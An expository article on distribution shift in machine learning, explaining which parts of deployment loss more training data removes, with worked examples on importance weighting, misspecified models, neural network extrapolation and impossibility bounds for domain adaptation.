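# Distribution shift and the deployment loss that more training data does not remove

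## What deployment loss consists of, and which parts more data removes

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system's training data came from and those in which people later use the system. Spam filtering is a common simple example. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who trains a filter on a company mailbox and then copies its settings to a home computer. Private messages have different senders, attachments and topics, so the filter is likely to mark many of them as spam. Distribution shift can also affect systems that do more than label data. A system that acts as people intend throughout its training distribution may stop doing so in deployment, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of that field, devotes a whole part to this problem.

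More training data, the usual remedy for a model that makes too many mistakes, reduces only part of the loss under distribution shift. The other part stays the same however many examples come from the same source. A little algebra separates the two parts.

### Training, deployment and the kinds of shift

Let $P$ be the probabilities with which pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct output occur in training, and let $Q$ be the probabilities with which they occur in deployment. Much of the literature calls $P$ the source and $Q$ the target. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad the output of a model $h$ is when the correct output is $y$. The simplest one, the 0-1 loss, equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of $h$ is its expected loss:

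$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(h(x), y)], \qquad R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

With the 0-1 loss, $R_Q(h)$ is the share of deployment cases that $h$ gets wrong. Training picks $h$ from a model class $H$, the set of rules it can return, such as all straight lines or every setting of the weights of one neural network. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, picks the member of $H$ with the lowest average loss on the training sample.

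$P$ and $Q$ can differ in several ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change frequency while the correct output for each input, or its distribution, stays the same. For example, family letters are rare at the office and common at home, but they are not spam in either place. Label shift changes how common each label is but not the mix of messages within each label, as when one mailbox gets more spam of the same sort. Under concept shift, the relationship between input and output changes, as when an employee wants the trade newsletter at work but counts it as spam at home. Feng and Tian (2024) call this posterior drift in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*. Old data predictably mislead under concept shift, but it is more puzzling that loss can persist under covariate shift, where every training label is still correct in deployment.

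### The four terms

Write $\hat h_n$ for the model that training returns from $n$ samples of $P$. Let $h_P$ be the member of $H$ with the lowest risk on $P$, $h_Q$ the member with the lowest risk on $Q$, and $R_Q^*$ the lowest risk on $Q$ that any rule at all could reach, inside $H$ or outside it. Then

$$R_Q(\hat h_n) = \underbrace{R_Q^*}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{R_Q(h_Q) - R_Q^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R_Q(h_P) - R_Q(h_Q)}_{\text{mismatch gap}} + \underbrace{R_Q(\hat h_n) - R_Q(h_P)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

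The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds whatever the class and whatever the shift, provided the best members exist.

Noise is the loss of a predictor built with perfect knowledge of $Q$. If two people disagree about identical messages, no filter can satisfy both. Statisticians often call noise irreducible error, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the term this way, for the error inherent in random labelling.

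Approximation error comes from the limits of $H$. A learner with unlimited data from $Q$ itself would still have this error, so distribution shift does not cause it, and only a richer class removes it.

The mismatch gap is the loss that comes from training on the wrong distribution. Even with endless data, training on $P$ approaches $h_P$, which may be a poor choice for $Q$. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, assume in their main theorems that the gap is zero, to isolate other sources of difficulty. They note that without this assumption, the gap adds an unavoidable term to the loss. In linear regression the gap has a closed form, which appears as a term in the risk formula of *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024). The term is the squared distance between the best coefficients for $P$ and the best coefficients for $Q$, weighted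 by how the inputs vary under $Q$, and it does not depend on the sample size.

Under covariate shift, the gap is zero if $H$ contains the true relationship and every situation with positive probability in deployment also has positive probability in training, a condition called overlap or coverage. The gap can be positive if coverage fails, or if $H$ is misspecified, meaning that it lacks the true relationship and its best approximation depends on where the inputs fall.

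The estimation error is the only one of the four terms that depends on $n$. It can be negative when an unrepresentative sample happens to shift the model in a direction that lowers its loss on $Q$. It tends to zero as $n$ grows under two standard conditions: $\hat h_n$ approaches the performance of $h_P$ on $P$, and closeness on $P$ forces the two models to be close on $Q$. The loss that then remains above the best that $H$ can achieve on $Q$ is the irreducible deployment loss, which equals the mismatch gap.

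### "Irreducible loss" in scaling laws

Researchers who study how language models improve with size use a nearly identical phrase for something else. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the losses of models of images, video, text with images, and mathematics problems to curves of the form

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha},$$

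where $x$ is the number of parameters, the amount of computation or, in a few cases, the size of the dataset. They call the constant $L_\infty$ the irreducible loss and read it as an estimate of the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains for a perfect model. The shrinking part estimates the divergence between the model's distribution and the true one. For images of 8 by 8 pixels the fitted constant is 3.12 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information), and at a billion parameters the formula leaves only about 0.02 above it. The reading rests on an assumption that the same researchers state openly: an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data distribution exactly.

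*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives the version that practitioners know best, $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. $E$, the entropy of natural text, is noise. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the approximation error of a finite network, and $B/D^{\beta}$ combines estimation error with the effect of stopping training after finitely many steps. The formula has no term for the mismatch gap because it describes loss on the distribution that supplied the training text. Two later derivations also treat the floor as entropy. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), it is the conditional entropy of the output given the input, which neither more parameters nor more data can lower. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), it is the entropy rate of the text, a property of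 the data alone.

A model can reach its scaling-law floor on $P$ and still have a large irreducible deployment loss on $Q$. If we trained models on growing samples of $P$ and fitted a curve to their losses on $Q$, the curve would level off at the sum of noise, approximation error and mismatch gap, and we could not work out the size of each from its shape. Even the sum can be hard to estimate. For mathematics problems that require extrapolation, Henighan and colleagues obtained a constant of 0.28 nats per token when they varied model size and 0.14 when they varied computation, though they suspect that a training setting called weight decay distorted the second fit. In most of their other domains, the two constants agree well.

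### What the usual generalisation bound covers

Learning theory has a standard guarantee about estimation error, and it concerns $P$ only. It uses the VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label correctly whatever the labels are. Half-planes can do this for three points in the plane and for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of $n$ independent samples from $P$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

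$$R_P(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left(d \ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $\hat R_n(h)$ is the average loss on the sample and $d$ is the VC dimension. Apart from the logarithm, the margin is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. For half-planes with $\delta = 0.05$ it comes to about 0.12 at ten thousand samples and about 0.014 at a million.

The proof refines the law of large numbers. An average over independent draws approaches the expectation under the distribution that produced them, and the VC dimension limits how far the average for any member of $H$ can be from its expectation. None of the draws come from $Q$, so the proof does not bound the loss under $Q$. A held-out test set has the same limitation if it is drawn from $P$, as most developers' test sets are.

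Theorists have extended the bound to $Q$ by adding terms for the difference between the two distributions. Feng and Tian present one such result, which goes back to Ben-David and co-workers, for classification without noise:

$$R_Q(\hat h_n) \le \min_{h \in H} R_Q(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_P|f_Q(x) - f_P(x)| + 2\,d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $f_P$ and $f_Q$ are the true labelling rules in training and deployment. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to the same event. More data shrinks only the term that contains $n$.

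The other terms do not necessarily represent loss that must remain, since this is an upper bound and the true loss may be far below it. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which the class consists of thresholds on a line, the true threshold is at 1/2, training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2, and deployment inputs are uniform from 0 to 1. The total variation distance is 1/2, which makes the bound above larger than 1 and therefore uninformative. A finer divergence that takes the class into account is still 1/4, which seems to rule out any guarantee below that. Yet no threshold has more than twice as much error on $Q$ as on $P$, so the deployment error falls towards zero at the rate $1/n$, the same rate as if the training data had come from $Q$.

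### When several models fit training equally well

The decomposition treats $h_P$ as a single model, but often many members of $H$ share the lowest risk on $P$. The mismatch gap then depends on which of them training selects.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a textbook epidemic model in which susceptible people become infected and later recover. The model has two parameters, a transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and case counts determine little beyond that difference. A transmission rate of 0.4 per day with infections lasting ten days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 2.3 per day with infections lasting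 half a day. By the model's equations, about 40% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 1% at the peak of the second. In the paper's simulations, the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure was enough to determine the forecast. Counting more early cases would hardly help, so epidemiologists also use information on how long patients stay infectious and how often people meet.

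The same researchers found the effect in real data. They used the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to build 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. The models differed only in which variant represented each cluster of highly correlated variants. All of them performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so a developer could have learned very little from the British test set about which models would do well in the other group.

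D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the case of several equally good models from structural failure, where the best model on $P$ has to rely on something that will be missing in deployment. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In structural failure, $P$ determines a single $h_P$ that is wrong for deployment, so two training runs would probably fail in the same way. When several models are equally good, the runs fail differently, so an easy test for this case is to retrain with a new random seed and compare results on shifted data. The test can miss cases because a handful of seeds explores only a small part of the set of equally good models.

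### Irreducible with respect to what

Irreducible deployment loss depends on the combination of a fixed $P$, a method and a set of assumptions, and changing any of these may remove it. Adding deployment examples to the training set changes $P$, and weighting the old examples differently changes the method. Another of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples shows the role of assumptions. Training inputs lie on one sphere and deployment inputs on a larger sphere around the same centre. No deployment input occurs in training, so coverage fails completely. But if the class $H$ contains only flat boundaries through the centre, a boundary that is right on the small sphere is also right on the large one, so this assumption about $H$ prevents any loss from the missing coverage.

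When a model does worse in deployment than in training, then, three quite different situations may lie behind it.

One is loss that a better method removes from the same data. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) analyses a population of two groups, in which training gives one group the weight $\lambda$ while that group makes up a share $\pi$ of deployment. Under smoothness and convexity conditions the mismatch is at most a constant times $(\lambda - \pi)^2$, whatever the sample size. Setting $\lambda = \pi$ removes it, at a price in estimation error, whose bound is proportional to

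$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_0}$$

for $n_1$ examples of the group and $n_0$ of everyone else. Suppose that a group supplies 10 of 1,000 training examples and 20% of deployment. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 makes that bound about 4.6 times as large. The increase fades as both groups' samples grow, whereas the mismatch would have stayed. A theorem in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a sharper contrast: all the labels are correct, one training method keeps its deployment loss above a positive constant as $n$ grows, and selecting which examples to train on brings the loss to zero. The construction changes the dimension and the input distributions along with $n$, so it is not quite a case of more samples from a fixed $P$.

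In another situation, the training distribution $P$ is compatible with two different worlds that require different outputs on $Q$. No number of samples from $P$ can determine which world is real, so no learner can remove the loss without a different kind of data or new assumptions. Statisticians say that the correct behaviour is not identifiable from such data. The early epidemic comes close to this. When a loss is of this kind, the error curve flattens as training samples are added. Simulations in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (2020) produced curves of that shape. When the training and deployment tasks were far apart, additional training-task samples eventually stopped helping, while additional deployment-task samples continued to lower the error. Because the simulations used one simple method, the curves alone are not enough to determine whether the limit came from the method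 or the data.

Finally, the loss may be ordinary estimation error that the shift multiplies. The relevant quantity is the density ratio, the probability of a situation under $Q$ divided by its probability under $P$. For squared loss under covariate shift, with the true regression function as the benchmark, *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that the excess risk in deployment is at most the largest density ratio times the excess risk in training. If that ratio is 200, deployment can be 200 times worse, and it still tends to zero whenever the training excess does. The shift can also slow the rate itself. Hanneke and Kpotufe define a transfer exponent $\rho$ by requiring that, for some constant $C_\rho$ and every $h$ in $H$,

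$$\mathcal{E}_Q(h)^{\rho} \le C_\rho\, \mathcal{E}_P(h),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess over the best member of $H$. With $\rho = 1$ the shift costs a constant factor, as in the threshold example. With $\rho = 2$, guaranteeing half the deployment error takes a quarter of the training error. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) restates this as an effective sample size of $n^{1/\rho}$, so that a million training samples with $\rho = 2$ are worth roughly a thousand from deployment. That is a steep discount, but the error has no floor.

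### A rare state, worked through

One example can move between these situations with the change of a single number. Suppose that a certain kind of state makes up 20% of deployment and a fraction $p$ of training. One training example of it is enough for the learner to handle it correctly from then on. Without any example the learner guesses between two answers and is wrong half the time. All other states are easy and there is no noise. The probability that $n$ independent training samples contain no example of the state is $(1-p)^n$, so the expected deployment loss is

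$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times (1-p)^n = 0.1\,(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of training, $p$ | $n$ = 1,000 | $n$ = 10,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0999 | 0.0990 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.0000045 | effectively 0 |

With $p = 0$ the loss is 0.1 for every $n$. Training loss on the other states can still fall to zero, and no test set drawn from $P$ would reveal the problem. The whole 0.1 is mismatch gap, and it is an average. If the state always calls for the same answer, it adds either 0 or 0.2 to a particular model's loss, depending on whether the model has that answer right, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases.

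With $p = 0.001$, all of the loss is estimation error. At a thousand samples, the rare state contributes about 0.00018 to the expected loss on $P$ and 0.037 to the expected loss on $Q$, which is 200 times as much because the density ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.001. With ten times as much data, both contributions are close to zero.

The middle row shows a case that is hard to diagnose in a deployed system. At ten thousand samples, a state with a one-in-a-million chance per sample of appearing in training adds 0.0990 to the loss, and a state that can never appear adds 0.1. Measured loss can't practically distinguish the two. A developer who concludes from a flat curve that more data cannot help would be wrong about the rare state, if only in principle.

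A difference in frequencies does no harm by itself. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, derives an identity for a model whose world alternates between a calm regime and a crisis regime. If crises make up a share $\pi$ of training and $q$ of deployment, then

$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = (q - \pi)\,(R_{\text{crisis}}(h) - R_{\text{calm}}(h)).$$

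A single independent researcher wrote the preprint, but this formula takes one line to verify. Suppose the rare state replaces the crisis, with $q = 0.2$ and $\pi = 0.001$. A model that lacks the state has risk 0.5 there and 0 elsewhere, so its deployment and training risks differ by 0.0995. After one example, the model's risk is 0 both in the rare state and elsewhere, so the difference is also 0, even though the state's frequencies in training and deployment are as far apart as before.

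The example also assumes that the state's share of deployment is known. Poudel used 25 years of global stock index data to test a penalty based on the identity. When calculated with the share of crisis periods that later occurred, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the actual differences between training and deployment loss. An estimate from the training period alone showed no significant correlation with those differences. The timing of the next crisis was not detectable in the data, although features of past crises were.

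## Fitting a straight line to a curve and using it on another range

In the rare-state example, the learner lacked information about one kind of state. Deployment loss can also remain with unlimited, correct training labels if the model is too simple for the true relationship. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) analysed this case for sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs are distributed differently from those in the population of interest. The paper studied maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. When errors are normal with constant variance, this method is equivalent to least squares.

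When the class is misspecified, maximum likelihood on samples from $P$ converges to $h_P$, which generally differs from $h_Q$. Shimodaira showed that multiplying each sample's log-likelihood by the density ratio makes the estimate converge to $h_Q$ instead, and that these weights are the best choice in large samples. If the class contains the true relationship, ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights all samples equally, is best.

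### The parabola

Suppose that $y = x^2$ with no noise, and that the model class consists of all straight lines. Training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and deployment inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$. This is covariate shift, since the correct output for any $x$ is $x^2$ in both training and deployment.

The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. On $[0,1]$ both equal $1/12$, so the slope is 1. The line has to pass through the point of averages, $(1/2, 1/3)$, so with growing data the fit approaches $x - 1/6$. Its mean squared errors on the two ranges are

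$$\int_0^1 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\right)^2 dx = \frac{1}{180}, \qquad \int_1^2 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\right)^2 dx = \frac{241}{180}.$$

A developer who tested the line on fresh inputs from $[0,1]$ would measure a loss of about 0.0056. In deployment, the loss is about 1.34. At $x = 2$, the line predicts 1.83, but the correct value is 4.

The best line on $[1,2]$ is $3x - 13/6$, with a loss of only $1/180$. It differs from the fitted line, $x - 1/6$, by $2(x-1)$, and the average square of that difference over $[1,2]$ is $4/3$. In the four-term decomposition, noise is zero, approximation error is $1/180$ and the mismatch gap is $4/3$. More training points between 0 and 1 would not reduce this gap, because they would only locate $x - 1/6$ more precisely.

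### Weighting the samples

If 10% of the training inputs come from $[1,2]$ and the rest from $[0,1]$, the unweighted fit approaches a steeper line, $\tfrac{21}{13}x - \tfrac{17}{39}$. Its deployment loss is about 0.285, much less than 1.34 but still about 50 times the loss of the best line. Nine tenths of the data lie where the parabola is flatter, and fitting them well makes the line less accurate on $[1,2]$.

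Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in training and deployment. The reason takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)] = \int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y)\mid x]\;p(x)\,dx = R_Q(h).$$

The weighted average loss on training data therefore estimates the deployment risk, and minimising it leads to $h_Q$ even if the class is misspecified. In the example, $w$ is 0 on $[0,1]$ and 10 on $[1,2]$, so the weighted fit uses only a tenth of the data. It approaches $3x - 13/6$. A large-sample calculation gives it an average deployment risk of about $1/180 + 1/(7n)$, where the second term is about 0.00014 for a thousand samples.

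| Model | Training inputs | Weights | Loss on $[1,2]$ as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | all from $[0,1]$ | equal | 241/180 ≈ 1.34 |
| Line | 10% from $[1,2]$ | equal | ≈ 0.285 |
| Line | 10% from $[1,2]$ | density ratio | 1/180 ≈ 0.0056 |
| Quadratic | all from $[0,1]$ | equal | 0 |

So a better method removes the 0.28 difference in loss between the second and third rows using the same labelled data, but it needs to know where deployment inputs fall. Feng and Tian (2024) point out in *Lecture 3*, part of a short course on transfer learning, that unlabelled deployment inputs are enough in many cases, while having no deployment data is generally not enough.

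Weighting cannot help in the first row. Every training input is in $[0,1]$, so every weight is zero. The weighted loss is therefore zero for every line, and minimizing it does not favor any line over another.

### When the class contains the truth

In the last row of the table, the model class makes up for the missing overlap, as in the earlier example of the two spheres. Three distinct points determine a quadratic, so a quadratic model trained on three noiseless points from $[0,1]$ recovers $x^2$ and is exactly right on $[1,2]$, even with no training inputs from that range.

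Feng and Tian's slides explain why this works for any well-specified model, meaning one whose class contains the true relationship. At each input, the true conditional distribution of the output has the lowest expected negative log-likelihood. A parameter value that produces this distribution at every input is therefore also best on average, however often each input occurs. It is optimal for both $P$ and $Q$, so the mismatch gap is zero. The training data must also vary enough to determine the parameters. When they do, the error in the estimated coefficients of a linear regression is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the expected squared error in deployment is the noise variance $\sigma^2$ plus a term of order $1/n$.

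The shift still affects the size of that term. Suppose the outputs of the parabola have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In large samples, the quadratic fit has an average excess loss of $3\sigma^2/n$ on the training range $[0,1]$, or $\sigma^2/n$ for each coefficient. On the deployment range $[1,2]$, the average excess loss is $255\sigma^2/n$, which is 85 times larger. Both tend to zero as $n$ grows.

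Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turned this into a general theorem. They use the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly observations from a given distribution constrain the parameters. Write $I_P$ and $I_Q$ for its values in training and deployment. Once $n$ passes a threshold, the excess deployment risk of plain maximum likelihood is, with high probability, at most a constant times

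$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(I_Q\, I_P^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure. The inverse $I_P^{-1}$ represents the uncertainty that training leaves in the parameters, and $I_Q$ the cost of that uncertainty in deployment. For the quadratic, the trace is the 255 computed above.

The bound does not require a finite density ratio, so it covers cases without overlap. Ge and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same trace. It shows that no algorithm can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor and the logarithm in the worst case over a neighbourhood of possible true parameters. Shimodaira had proved maximum likelihood optimal only among its weighted versions, and only in the limit of large samples. In another example from Ge and colleagues, the inputs are $d$ independent standard normal variables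 in training, and their mean shifts by a vector $\alpha$ in deployment. The trace is then $\|\alpha\|^2 + d$. With ten variables and a shift of length 10, it rises from 10 to 110, so the same guarantee in deployment requires about eleven times as much training data.

### Using a bigger model instead

*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) reports the criticism that importance weighting is unnecessary if the model is complex enough to contain the truth, and replies that overly complex models have huge variance. The parabola illustrates this, since cubic and fourth-degree polynomials also contain $x^2$. Trained on $[0,1]$ with noisy outputs, they have excess training losses of $4\sigma^2/n$ and $5\sigma^2/n$, hardly more than the quadratic's. On $[1,2]$, their excess losses are $5{,}884\sigma^2/n$ and $151{,}805\sigma^2/n$. The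 excess loss of all three models goes to zero as $n$ grows, but the fourth-degree model needs about 600 times as much data as the quadratic to reach the same excess loss on $[1,2]$.

Choosing the degree by ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a test set, does not avoid the problem, because the held-out data also come from $P$. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proposed weighting the held-out losses by the density ratio as well. They fitted lines to a curved function, with 150 noisy training points centred on 1 and test points centred on 2. The fit used weights $w^\lambda$, and cross-validation chose $\lambda$ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted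 cross-validation, close to the 0.069 achievable by choosing $\lambda$ from the test errors themselves.

Weights therefore have a second use, estimating deployment risk, that remains even when the model is correct. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that an unbiased estimate of this risk generally requires weighting, even where finding the best predictor may not.

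### What weighting costs

The first drawback of weighting is higher variance. If the training set is again the mixed one, with 10% of inputs from $[1,2]$, but the truth is now a straight line with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, unweighted least squares has an excess deployment loss of about $6.2\sigma^2/n$. The weighted fit effectively uses only $n/10$ points, so its excess loss is $20\sigma^2/n$. This is more than three times as large, with no offsetting benefit, as expected from Ge and colleagues' general comparison of the two bounds.

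If the true function is the parabola, weighting gives lower loss once the variance it adds falls below the 0.28 of loss it removes. For $\sigma = 1$, the break-even point under these large-sample formulas is near 50 training examples. Only about five of those would lie in $[1,2]$, so the figure is rough, but it illustrates Shimodaira's finding that at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio. Using the exponent $\lambda$ and capping the largest weights are two ways to get such intermediate weights.

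In applied work, weighting can easily increase error. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) predicted missing test results for some students and checked several weighting schemes against mathematics scores, which were available for the target group. A flexible tree-based model without weights had a root-mean-square error of 51.53, and every weighted version did worse. One attempted remedy was to drop two variables that strongly predicted a student's group but not the score, but the weighted versions still did worse.

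The density ratio is also usually unknown. Feng and Tian's bound for weighted training with estimated weights contains a term proportional to the average error in those weights. More labelled training examples alone do not remove that term. The developer also needs a better estimate of the ratio, which requires more inputs from deployment.

With many input variables, the ratio is hard to estimate. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, give upper bounds on excess risk that shrink, up to logarithmic factors, like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $p$ is the number of input variables and $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the functions involved. With $\beta = 2$ and $p = 20$, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. If two learned features carry everything relevant to the output, weighting by those features replaces $p$ with 2,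 and halving the bound takes eight times as much data. Good features also leave out changes in variables unrelated to the output, which alter the weights and can add variance even when the ratio is known exactly. But if the learned features omit relevant information, the bound includes extra error terms for that loss.

Most of this theory also assumes that the ratio has an upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimators for ratios without one, which extends weighting to situations that are extremely rare in training. But if a situation never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite, and Feng and Tian call this case "not fixable in general".

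### Networks that can fit every training point

Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified. That is a reasonable guess, but their theorem also requires the sample size to exceed a polynomial in the number of parameters and the training data to determine every parameter. An overparameterised network, one with more parameters than it needs to fit its training set, typically satisfies neither condition. They also cite a 2023 result by Ma and co-workers that unweighted training can be provably suboptimal for kernel methods, which search an infinite-dimensional class of smooth functions, even when that class contains the true function.

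Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, use a line fitted to a higher-order polynomial as the standard example of a model for which importance weights matter. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. When a network classifies every training example correctly, there is no such trade-off. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with the relative weight of the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weightings.

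The likely mechanism is known from work on linear classifiers. When a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the size of the parameters, and the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so reweighting them does not move it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. However, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the demonstrations had all used losses with exponential tails, a family that includes cross-entropy. Byrd and Lipton themselves also recovered part of the effect of reweighting with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters.

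Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. With the standard loss, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With a weighted loss, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, and the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

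These experiments are indirect evidence, because they weighted classes, whereas covariate shift calls for weights on regions of the input. The mechanism should still carry over. If a network reproduces $x^2$ almost perfectly on both $[0,1]$ and $[1,2]$, the same functions minimise the weighted and the unweighted loss, and there is hardly any mismatch gap left to remove. Recent work on covariate shift itself partly agrees. A literature review in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of conditions under which unweighted neural regression stays accurate in deployment. *TabPFN* (2025) compared methods for covariate shift on problems with a single input variable, and TabPFN, a network pre-trained on many synthetic tables, had the lowest error in every setting. However, Jiao and colleagues' combination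 of learned features and weights had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets, so weighting can still help when data are limited.

All this assumes that the training data cover the range where the model is used. Outside that range, flexibility does not make a network accurate the way the right formula did for the quadratic model. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on $x^2$ over $[-3,3]$ and evaluated them on $[-6,6]$. All of them fitted the training range almost exactly and departed from the parabola outside it. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, is piecewise linear, and beyond the data it extends the last linear piece. If that piece has the parabola's slope at $x = 3$, the network predicts about $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. More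 data within $[-3,3]$ would bring the slope closer to 6 but would not remove that error of 9.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, had already proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks become linear along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the training range. Networks with other units extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues' network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. In Xu and colleagues' tests, two-layer networks with squaring units successfully extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer networks with the same units did not, because the extra layers add higher powers.

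Rocha and colleagues distinguish two requirements that also apply to the polynomial results. The model class must be able to represent the true relationship, and the training data must determine which member of the class it is. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but training data from three teeth does not determine the other forty-seven. Their evidence for divergence comes from small regression networks without the normalisation layers of larger systems. They cite other experiments in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This limits how large the error can grow, but the constant still comes from the training data, without any information from the new range.

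## Inputs that training never covers: the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

The quadratic model predicted the parabola correctly outside its training range because it had the right formula built in, but for most practical problems nobody knows the right formula in advance. Without that knowledge, a short argument gives a minimum loss that no learner can avoid. The same argument underlies the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, the branch of learning theory that studies how to predict on one distribution with labelled data from another.

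### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose that a share $q$ of deployment inputs falls in a region that has probability zero in training, and that any labelling of this region is possible. Now imagine two worlds, A and B, whose labels agree everywhere outside the region and are opposite everywhere inside it. Training samples follow exactly the same distribution in both worlds. A learner therefore returns the same model in both or, if it makes random choices, the same models with the same probabilities. Whatever label the model gives to an input in the region, that label is wrong in exactly one of the worlds. The expected deployment errors $E_A$ and $E_B$ therefore satisfy

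$$E_A + E_B \ge q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max(E_A, E_B) \ge \frac{q}{2}.$$

The argument does not use the number of samples $n$, so the bound holds however large $n$ is. No higher bound is possible, because a learner that flips a fair coin for each input in the region gets an expected error of exactly $q/2$ from the region in both worlds. The rare state that never occurred in training was an example, with $q = 0.2$ and an expected loss of 0.1.

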